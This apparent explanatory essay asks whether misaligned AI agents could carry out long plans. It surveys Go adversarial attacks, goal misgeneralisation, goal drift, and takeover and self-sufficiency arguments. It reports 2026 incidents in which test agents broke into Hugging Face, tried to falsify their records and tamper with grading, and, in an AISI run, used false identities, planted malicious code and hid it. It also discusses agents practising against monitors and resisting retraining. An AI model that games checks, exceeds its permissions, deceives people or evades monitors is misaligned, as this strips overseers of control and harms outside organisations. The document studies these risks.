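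*When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured this difference in agents that had learned simple games, such as small versions of poker, by playing against themselves. Each agent then lost some of its available moves, chosen either at random or by an adversary. In variants of one poker game, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times with 50 game states to 4.8 times with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover. These programs were tiny compared with a modern language model, but the trend is plausible because a larger game gives an adversary more weak points to choose from.

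### Weather, markets and outages

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five language models in a grid game that changes independently of the player's plans. The player has to collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door. It sees only nearby squares, its view contains errors, and some squares stay hidden until it spends resources to reveal them. Hazards spread across the grid, and every 25 steps a hidden "weather" setting can change how reliably the player moves. Every 50 steps, the game transports the player to another square, and at step 100 the player's movement and sensors change.

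| Model | Success, 6×6 grid | Success, 8×8 grid | Success, 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 games, so gaps of ten points may be due to chance. In the games they won, the four better models took between 23 and 85 steps on average, depending on the model and the grid, so many of their wins must have come before the change at step 100.

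Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then tested disturbances one at a time. Faster-spreading hazards generally lowered success rates, but other disturbances had mixed effects. GPT-5.2 did much worse with a few hidden squares, yet it won nearly every game when it was transported every ten steps, perhaps because this revealed more of the grid. Each result comes from only five games, so one lucky win raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. The tests also left out weather, the disturbance most like a new rule.

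*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead replayed real news, market prices, company filings and social media posts from March 2026 onwards, which the models could not have seen in training. Agents worked on eight jobs, each lasting between two weeks and two months, and decided when to wake up and check for new events.

Routine jobs often went well. In one, models had to report three prices every hour for two weeks, while the exchanges had nine outages, maintenance periods or other faults. Three of the eight models scored 100 per cent with at least one way of scheduling their work. Interpreting the news was much harder. In a month-long forecasting job, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always gave the average frequency of "yes" would score 0. The best average score was about 34, and four models scored below 0 however they scheduled their work.

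Checking for changes more often could make an agent's forecasts worse. GPT-5.6 terra scored 34.2 when it wrote a program to monitor the news and control when it woke, but −5.4 when it woke on a regular schedule. Jin and colleagues found that agents on the schedule kept moving their forecasts towards certainty and were often wrong. This qualifies the argument that an agent can steer through an unpredictable world by checking it often, because the agent also has to avoid overreacting to what it sees.

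Other failures were mostly unrelated to the news. One Claude Haiku agent produced a daily digest for a week, was inactive for three weeks, and then tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day. Differences between repeated runs of the same setup explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or schedule did. Jin and colleagues left out the most powerful models because of their cost, so these scores probably understate what the best agents could do.

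### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Neither test had an opponent that studied the agent. The clearest evidence about such opponents comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary in repeated games against a frozen copy of it. While planning its moves, the adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's reply in any position.

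The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect in time. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. Human experts could also learn the strategy and use it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

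KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing the trap. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries.

- Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, one new adversary won 91 per cent of games by a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Training it took 6 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, using a larger ring.
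- Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, beat it 81 per cent of the time.
- Finally, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. It lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary that used a version of the same ring attack.

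Longer thinking gave KataGo some protection. In *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, an adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender won only 4 per cent when that defender searched eight times as much. The delivery agent might also avoid some traps by thinking longer before important decisions, though doing so did not make KataGo safe.

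The peer-reviewed version of the study, published by Tseng and colleagues in April 2025, still reports that no defence withstood attackers who could adapt. KataGo is nonetheless very strong in ordinary play. In a 2026 match described in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the world's leading professional needed a two-stone handicap and a time advantage to have a roughly equal chance. He won 2–1, apparently without using such an attack.

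A company that wanted to defeat its delivery agent could run copies of the agent thousands of times and look for situations that it misjudges, which was one of the main advantages of the adversary in Go. But Go is easy to simulate because its rules are simple and exact, whereas the company would need a realistic simulation of its delivery network. It would also need a reason to suspect the agent. The agent could gain the same advantage if the company relies on an automated monitor whose responses the agent can observe, because the agent could then practise against the monitor.

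### When the loser can learn

KataGo's weights, the numbers that determine how its neural network behaves, stay fixed after training, which Wang and colleagues state as an assumption of their attack. A program with fixed weights and no memory of earlier games can fall for the same trick repeatedly, whereas a person can lose once, work out what happened and avoid the ring in the next game. Tseng and colleagues report that the attack is easy to explain even to novices, and that defending against any attack that doesn't change takes little computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

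A delivery agent built on a language model would be somewhere between KataGo and a person. Its weights may be fixed, but it can read a record of its last defeat and act differently. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that similarly uses the history of a session to adapt to its opponent's mistakes, but its training assumed that these flawed opponents would not adapt in return. An opponent who knew how the program learned could make a few small mistakes to mislead it, then exploit the way it adapted.

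Ordinary training can also remove some weaknesses. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), programs trained to beat a player of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, gained about 1.0 unit per game against an early version of the player but only about 0.25 against later versions. These results are limited to the attackers tested, and a better attacker might have gained more.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attackers and a defender adapted to each other over eight generations. The attackers tried to disrupt a simulated self-driving car and humanoid robot, while the defender revised its protections. In the driving test, new attacks defeated old defences, and new defences restored some of the lost protection, but some failures persisted. The attackers later began to target the defence itself. The study ran each contest only once, so another run might have had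 a different winner, but it gives little reason to expect either side to gain a permanent lead just by learning.

Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a Go program while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. The difficulty for a misaligned agent is staying in use long enough to apply what it learns. KataGo can play again after a defeat, but a company that catches its agent falsifying scans may replace it the same day.

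### One attempt on each side

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will get only one attempt at aligning a superhuman AI system. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods must then work on a system strong enough to do so. If they fail then, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

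A system that tried to take power would have a similar problem, because it could study history and simulate people's responses but could not rehearse the real attempt against everyone who would try to stop it. Its knowledge of how governments, companies and other AI systems behave would come from a time when none of them was fighting it. If success in safe tests is weak evidence that an alignment method will work when it matters, then success in simulations is weak evidence that a takeover plan will work.

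One reply is that the system can practise parts of its plan. Suppose the plan has ten independent parts that must all succeed. The system can practise nine of them, and the tenth has a 60 per cent chance of success. If practice raises the chance of success for each of the nine from 90 to 99 per cent, the whole plan's chance rises from about 23 to 55 per cent, but more practice can't raise it above 60 per cent. The part the system can't practise may be how people react once they understand what is happening.

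The system may also be able to choose when to act, as Alex does in Cotra's story. People can make that choice harder by staging fake opportunities. If the company creates nine fake chances to switch off the monitoring for every real one, an agent that cannot tell them apart and acts on one at random has a 90 per cent chance of being caught. The agent would benefit greatly from learning to recognise the fakes, so their usefulness depends on how realistic they are.

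A third reply is that the system only has to do better than its opponents, who face the same unfamiliar world. If the company disconnected the delivery agent, its managers would have to run a network they no longer understood. This is a serious point, because an agent can make its removal disruptive without predicting everything that follows. But people would be less surprised than the agent by secret audits and backup systems they had planned themselves, and they could have AI tools of their own. They might also have an easier task, since closing the network for a week takes much less understanding than running it.

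The problem of the first attempt therefore gives people some protection against a system that judges its chances accurately and prefers to wait, but less against an overconfident system, which might try, fail and still do enormous damage. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked real organisations, provide separate evidence of how agents behave against real opponents.

### If people stopped working for it

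People could make an even larger change by stopping the work that keeps AI systems running. A system could also cause this itself by killing or disabling the people it depends on. Cotra has written about when AI systems might become self-sufficient, meaning they could maintain themselves and grow without human labour. This is a much harder standard to meet than outperforming people at work done on a computer.

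Electricity would be the most urgent need. Data centres mostly draw on power grids that people supply with fuel, keep in balance and repair after storms. Backup generators run out of fuel unless someone refills them. Solar panels and batteries could reduce the need for fuel but would still need repairs. Cooling pumps, fans and cables also break. The system would need robots that could find and fix these faults in buildings designed for human workers, and other robots to repair those robots.

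Chips would give the system more time. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years, and a quarter after about 13. To avoid shrinking indefinitely, the system would eventually have to make new ones. Let f be the share of chips that fail each year, and p the number of new chips made each year for every chip in use. From one year to the next, the stock is multiplied by

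1 + p − f,

so it shrinks whenever p is less than f. The same condition applies to robots, power equipment and the machines in the chip factories. A shortage of any one of them could eventually stop the rest. The most advanced chips, for example, require lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which relies on a long chain of specialised suppliers. A system could settle for older, simpler chips, but it would then have less computing power to run on.

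One objection to treating self-sufficiency as a requirement for takeover is that people might keep working. They would keep power stations running for their own homes and hospitals, even if the electricity also supplied a hostile system. The system could pay workers, threaten them or hide what it was doing. It could also use the years before its chips wore out to build automated factories, with people doing the tasks that robots could not yet do.

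This makes a takeover possible before the system is fully self-sufficient, but leaves it dependent on people who may strike, sabotage equipment or slowly work out what it is planning. This dependence also weakens the argument that a system could avoid the limits of long-range prediction by choosing a short plan. Breaking into computer networks might take a few days, but replacing the human economy that supports them would probably take years, and the system would have to do so in a world that no person or machine had ever managed.

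## Would the system's goal survive the change?

The delivery agent may start the year trying to raise the recorded on-time rate and no longer be trying to by December. Suppose it replaces doorstep deliveries with lockers and withdraws the drivers' scanners. The recorded rate depended on delivery scans, which nobody makes now. The agent may be as good at logistics as before, but it has to decide what "on time" means for a parcel in a locker.

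A goal can also fail to survive in less obvious ways. The change may reveal that the agent had a different goal all along, or the agent may gradually lose its goal through its own notes and habits.

### Running past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers first demonstrated it in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the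 agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often hit it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

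More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues, who replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. But developers have to know what to vary. The delivery company would have needed training records in which scans and deliveries did not match.

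The reward in CoinRun was correct, so this failure differs from rewarding the wrong target. Even if the company had rewarded real deliveries, its agent could have learned to pursue scans, because the two always occurred together. For the same reason, an agent that seems to pursue the recorded rate may be pursuing something that used to accompany it, such as short van rounds. If a reorganisation separated the two, the agent would appear to have changed its goal even though the goal had stayed the same.

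Sometimes an agent learns to value something that was only a means to earning reward. In another of the games, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

An agent also may not have a single goal for an observer to discover. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how good each situation was. The second component gave its highest ratings to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going in all 114 trials. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did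 not represent the coin at all.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) points out that a better world model can make this kind of failure worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. An accurate model of the reorganised network would help the delivery agent pursue whichever goal it turned out to have.

Similar failures have since appeared in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and the models learned to select answers by position instead of correctness. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related effect, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a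 model misaligned much more broadly. This is evidence that a model's behaviour can generalise in unwanted ways, but not that the model has acquired one lasting goal.

### What counts as on time in a locker?

A goal may also refer to something that the agent's world model no longer contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to translate its goal before it can plan.

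De Blanc proposes a function φ that gives, for each state s in the new model, a probability that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. He chooses φ so that the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The value of a new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o),

where the sum covers all the old states. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and discovers that there are five. His program matched the two ends with the old ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might instead stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected.

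The delivery agent's choice is less clear, because the old state "delivered on time" now covers two separate events, the parcel reaching a locker and the customer collecting it. The first can happen before the deadline and the second after it. Suppose the agent is comparing two plans for 100 parcels.

| | Large lockers outside town | Small lockers near homes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer collects by the deadline | 55 | 75 |
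| In a locker by the deadline, collected later | 40 | 10 |
| Reaches the locker late | 5 | 15 |

Let w be the value of a parcel that is waiting in a locker at the deadline, where an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a late one 0. The large lockers score 55 + 40w and the small ones 75 + 10w, so the agent should choose the large lockers if w is above 2/3 and the small ones if it is below. The agent cannot learn the right value of w from the old records, because in doorstep deliveries the parcel arrived and the customer received it at the same moment.

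A change can also merge states that the agent's goal values differently. Suppose the goal gives 1 point for an on-time delivery and 0 for an order the agent cancels, but the new database marks both as "closed". If eight in ten such orders used to be on-time deliveries, and the agent translates its goal using those past frequencies, every closed order is worth 0.8. The agent could then raise its score by cancelling any order that was likely to arrive late.

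An agent whose goal refers only to its own inputs, such as a number in a report, can avoid some of these difficulties because it can change its world model without changing its inputs. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory for designers, who care about the world and not about a signal the agent may manipulate. But a crude, misaligned goal of this kind could survive a change better than the goal people intended. However, de Blanc assumes that the inputs stay the same, which may not hold for the delivery agent, because it has replaced the system that produced its number.

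An ontological crisis doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acting. An agent built on a language model would probably pick a sensible reading of "on time", as a human manager would, and carry on. But two copies of the agent might pick different readings and so order different lockers.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

A capable agent might anticipate such changes and guard against them. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would all have a reason to preserve them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains the reasoning with an agent that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. The agent still wants paperclips when it decides, so it judges the change by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its present goal will probably produce more. By the same reasoning, the delivery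 agent would resist retraining, and might write down exactly what should count as on time before it withdrew the scanners.

The argument has exceptions. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a case in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip agent and orders it to change its goal. Depending on the threat, obeying might lead to more paperclips than refusing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent may also find it easier to make deals with others if it changes its goals.

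A more basic objection, similar to Thorstad's about power, is that an agent with several goals may not act on every reason that one of them gives it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, and it applies equally to goal preservation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that truly intelligent agents would need several values, as people do, to stay adaptable in an unpredictable world.

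An agent also has to know its goal before it can protect it. The delivery agent cannot write down the right definition of "on time" if its goal doesn't specify the value of w. Omohundro's argument concerns changes that the agent considers and rejects, so it gives much less reason to expect the goal to survive changes that the agent doesn't notice.

### Goals kept in notes and summaries

Current agents have many opportunities to change unnoticed. One is compaction, which happens when a long task is about to fill a model's context. The software running the model prompts it to summarize the work so far and discards the rest. The model then continues from the summary.

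Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what such summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to recreate a program from a working copy they could run but not read. They had to follow three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software's instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Some of the rise may therefore reflect which models wrote most of the later summaries.

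The agents kept the goal because they could recover it and their progress from the files they had written. The pattern was similar in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries lost 6.2 per cent of users' requests about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. A delivery agent that lost instructions in this way would remember to raise the on-time rate but forget that it must not cancel orders to do so. However, the lost rules did not explain when agents began to cheat in the programming test, because the cheating started before the first summary.

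Whether a misaligned goal would survive compaction depends on where it is stored. A poor summary doesn't affect a goal that training has built into the model's weights. But a scheme that the agent worked out during the task, and kept out of its files to avoid detection, could disappear as easily as a rule.

Agents whose long-term memory only added entries did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Dividing the work among copies is also risky because each copy may put its own role before the shared goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that do this, such as a checker that keeps rejecting results that are already good enough.

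### How far agents drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from the goal it began with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four models run a simulated investment fund. Each model's goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news stories and emails encouraged the model to pursue the other goal, but never ordered it to. The drift score compares the share of its budget that the model spent on investments serving its original goal with and without this pressure. If that share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the score was 0.2.

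When the instructions simply stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the models to ignore everything but the goal greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models generally drifted more by failing to undo earlier decisions than by making new bad ones. The researchers think the models drifted mainly because they copied the pattern of their own past behaviour, but they call part of the evidence for this only suggestive.

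Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found no drift apart from small fluctuations. But when the models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 quarters, several continued in the wrong direction over the next ten. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the assigned goal across tests of this kind.

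This makes it harder to remove a misaligned agent's influence. If the company replaced its delivery agent with a newer model but kept the old agent's files, the new model might continue the scheme even if it had no such goal of its own.

Goals can also drift more readily in one direction than the other. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on series of 12 programming requests with a standing rule, such as to skip a security check to save time. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini obeyed that rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth request. When the rule instead required the check and the comments argued for speed, the model drifted little. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to drift towards security and privacy, which their training had probably taught them to value, while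 Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted away from privacy.

These experiments cover goals that models received in their instructions. Arike and colleagues did not test goals acquired in training, which may be more stable, and Saebo's results suggest that such goals could pull an agent away from its instructions. The tests were also far shorter than a year of real work, and no agent in them changed the meaning of its own goal, as the delivery agent did. Drift would also be hard to identify in a changing network. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no general standard for distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation.

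### What drift means for danger

If the agent's goal survives, the agent can coordinate a scheme over many months. Menon and colleagues point out that the risk from deception is limited because current agents cannot hold to a goal for long, so agents that resist drift could be more dangerous if their goals are bad. Developers have good reasons to reduce drift anyway, because a company wants its delivery agent to remember instructions from months earlier.

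If the agent settles on a different goal, it may abandon its original scheme but keep the skill and access to carry out another. Suppose it signed exclusive contracts with every carrier to protect the recorded rate, then came to value the contracts themselves, much as the game-playing agent collected useless keys. It would resist giving them up even after they stopped helping deliveries. People who had worked out its first goal would also find its next actions harder to predict.

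An agent whose goal keeps drifting is unlikely to complete a year-long plan. It can still do harm in a day, and abandoning a plan does not undo the steps already taken. The drivers would still have lost their scanners, and the company would still be bound by the contracts. Drift could also move the agent towards what the company wants, if its training gave it good values. But an agent that has forgotten why it bypassed an auditor in March may have no reason to restore the auditor's access in June.

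## What did the unauthorised agent actions of 2026 show?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the goal and could stop the agent at any time. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing security tests acted against real organisations without permission, some of them for days. Investigators later read the agents' long records of their actions and reasoning. Nobody designed these incidents as experiments, so there are no control groups, but researchers can use the records to answer some of the same questions about plans, mistakes and goals.

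### Five days on a message board

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used in the way the task requires.

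Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. About 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with hard tasks and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

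| July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent with an impossible task posts a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents are using the board. |
| 9 | The first agent passes its notes to a newcomer that has the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer starts to assign work to others. |
| 10 | Another agent obtains working Hugging Face credentials, following up a request that the first agent made the day before. |
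| 11 | The agent with the credentials manages to read files on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of others drop their own projects to join in, and one runs its own code on the company's servers. |
| 12 | The agents gain wide access to Hugging Face's systems. At about 01:30, many of them stop running, including the main coordinators of the attack. |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the agents that remain. |

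Many of these steps depended on earlier ones, often taken by different agents. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrative access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on a single machine. Their findings stayed on the board, so the work could continue when an agent's run ended. METR found that nine of the 30 agents it sampled had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer's assignments.

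Five days is short for a long-horizon plan, but hundreds of agents were working in parallel, so their total labour may have amounted to weeks or more of human work. However, an attempt to enter a system usually succeeds or fails at once, so the agents could revise their plans quickly and never had to wait months for the result of a decision.

### A check that did not exist

The agents could have passed their tests without attacking anyone. Within hours of finding the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted it. They held back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and mistakenly expected a second check. They thought it would examine the record of each agent's actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

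The agents spent much of the next four days trying to get past it. The newcomer assigned other agents to three approaches: replacing the target program with an easier one, falsifying the record of their actions, and interfering with the grading. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

The agents therefore pursued a shared aim coherently, but a mistake in their world model made most of the work unnecessary. They had little chance to discover the mistake, because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. Some agents left behind programs to send information to the board after their runs ended. One of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer, but this was not enough to correct the mistake.

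### Whether the aim stayed the same

METR used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR's researchers did not check these classifications in detail, but the classifications fit what the agents accessed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

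However, agents often had no clear idea how the attack would serve their aim and hoped to find something useful. The newcomer thought Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the tests, and seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection.

Individual agents' priorities also changed. Each began with its own task, but many ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances. Some had little to lose because they believed seeing the flag had already disqualified them. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give it up, but agreed after others urged it to. Since OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, these agents may have been following an existing tendency rather than acquiring a new goal. Either way, the group's aim was more stable than its members' priorities.

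Ethical concerns seldom changed what the agents did, although many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. A more typical agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Problems they caused themselves

The agents' own activity kept changing the environment they worked in. The board became so crowded that at least two agents independently set up separate mailboxes, and others copied the idea. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted in another's name and triggered an action it had not intended. Agents soon began signing important messages cryptographically, although at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

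The agents also kept working after setbacks. When their working environments began to reset without explanation, one agent tried to cause a reset deliberately. It never reported back, so others warned the group not to repeat the test. Agents first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped that theory when others reported counterexamples. After several wrong predictions, one agent built an automatic log of when the resets happened. In the simulated shops, by contrast, many agents gradually stopped managing the business.

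METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the imagined check.

The agents responded unevenly when a real opponent intervened. After Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent told the board that its credential no longer worked. Another blamed an error on an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Others returned to attacking an internal OpenAI service and gained administrator access to it the same day.

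### What stopped the agents, and what continued

METR does not know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the agents would have continued for weeks or given up after finding nothing useful about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

Similar behaviour had already resumed after one interruption. Agents began using improvised message boards during training in May. Between 26 June and 4 July, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the same internal service, and their heavy traffic eventually caused an outage. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, erased the messages and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents had a new message board by the next day.

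OpenAI's findings suggest that the behaviour resumed after the interruption because of how the agents were trained, rather than because a single plan had continued. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels, so a new agent facing a similar task could repeat the behaviour without knowing about the earlier attempt. The problem could therefore persist even if no agent carried a plan from one attempt to the next.

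On 19 July, a scheme did continue through stored files. Agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found material earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Similarly, several models in the investment-fund experiment continued their predecessor's drift.

### An agent that answered its critics

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge in which AISI tested seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs, some against real people. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

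Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort between 25 and 28 July. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

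This is better evidence of adapting to an opponent than the Hugging Face attack, because the agent changed its approach in response to a particular person's objections while still trying to solve the challenge. But it failed. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual traffic.

AISI found that faulty instructions had led the agent, in some runs, to believe that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to complete the task and still went outside it. AISI does not know when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or to what extent it thought they were part of a fictional test.

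### Accidents or the pursuit of a goal

The Hugging Face attack counts against the idea that failures on long tasks are mostly scattered, because hundreds of agents made the same mistake and worked towards the same end. But these agents could copy one another, so the 700 attackers are not 700 independent results. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, but agents that worked for longer had more time to find it. In AISI's tests, about four in five runs with Mythos 5 contained no unauthorised action.

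The hot mess researchers had warned that failures could be consistent when training rewards the wrong target. OpenAI's investigation found examples of this. In one task, training rewarded an agent for copying a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI describes the models' actions during the incident as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

Both incidents involved sustained, unintended action over days, but nearly all of it was aimed at completing a test. Neither record contains a plan lasting months or a goal beyond the task that an agent pursued for its own sake. METR found that the agents tried to deceive automated checks much more often than they tried to deceive people. To keep a scheme going for a year, an agent would have to deceive people repeatedly, as the AISI agent tried to do for a few days.

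### Who noticed, and who wrote the accounts

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, while investigating a separate alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In June, for example, its staff had linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop it.

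The public record contains no months-long plans, but this is only weak evidence that agents cannot carry them out, because a quieter scheme might have escaped notice. The record also tends to overstate what agents can do, because agents that break the rules and achieve nothing attract little attention. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests are known to have used the main board.

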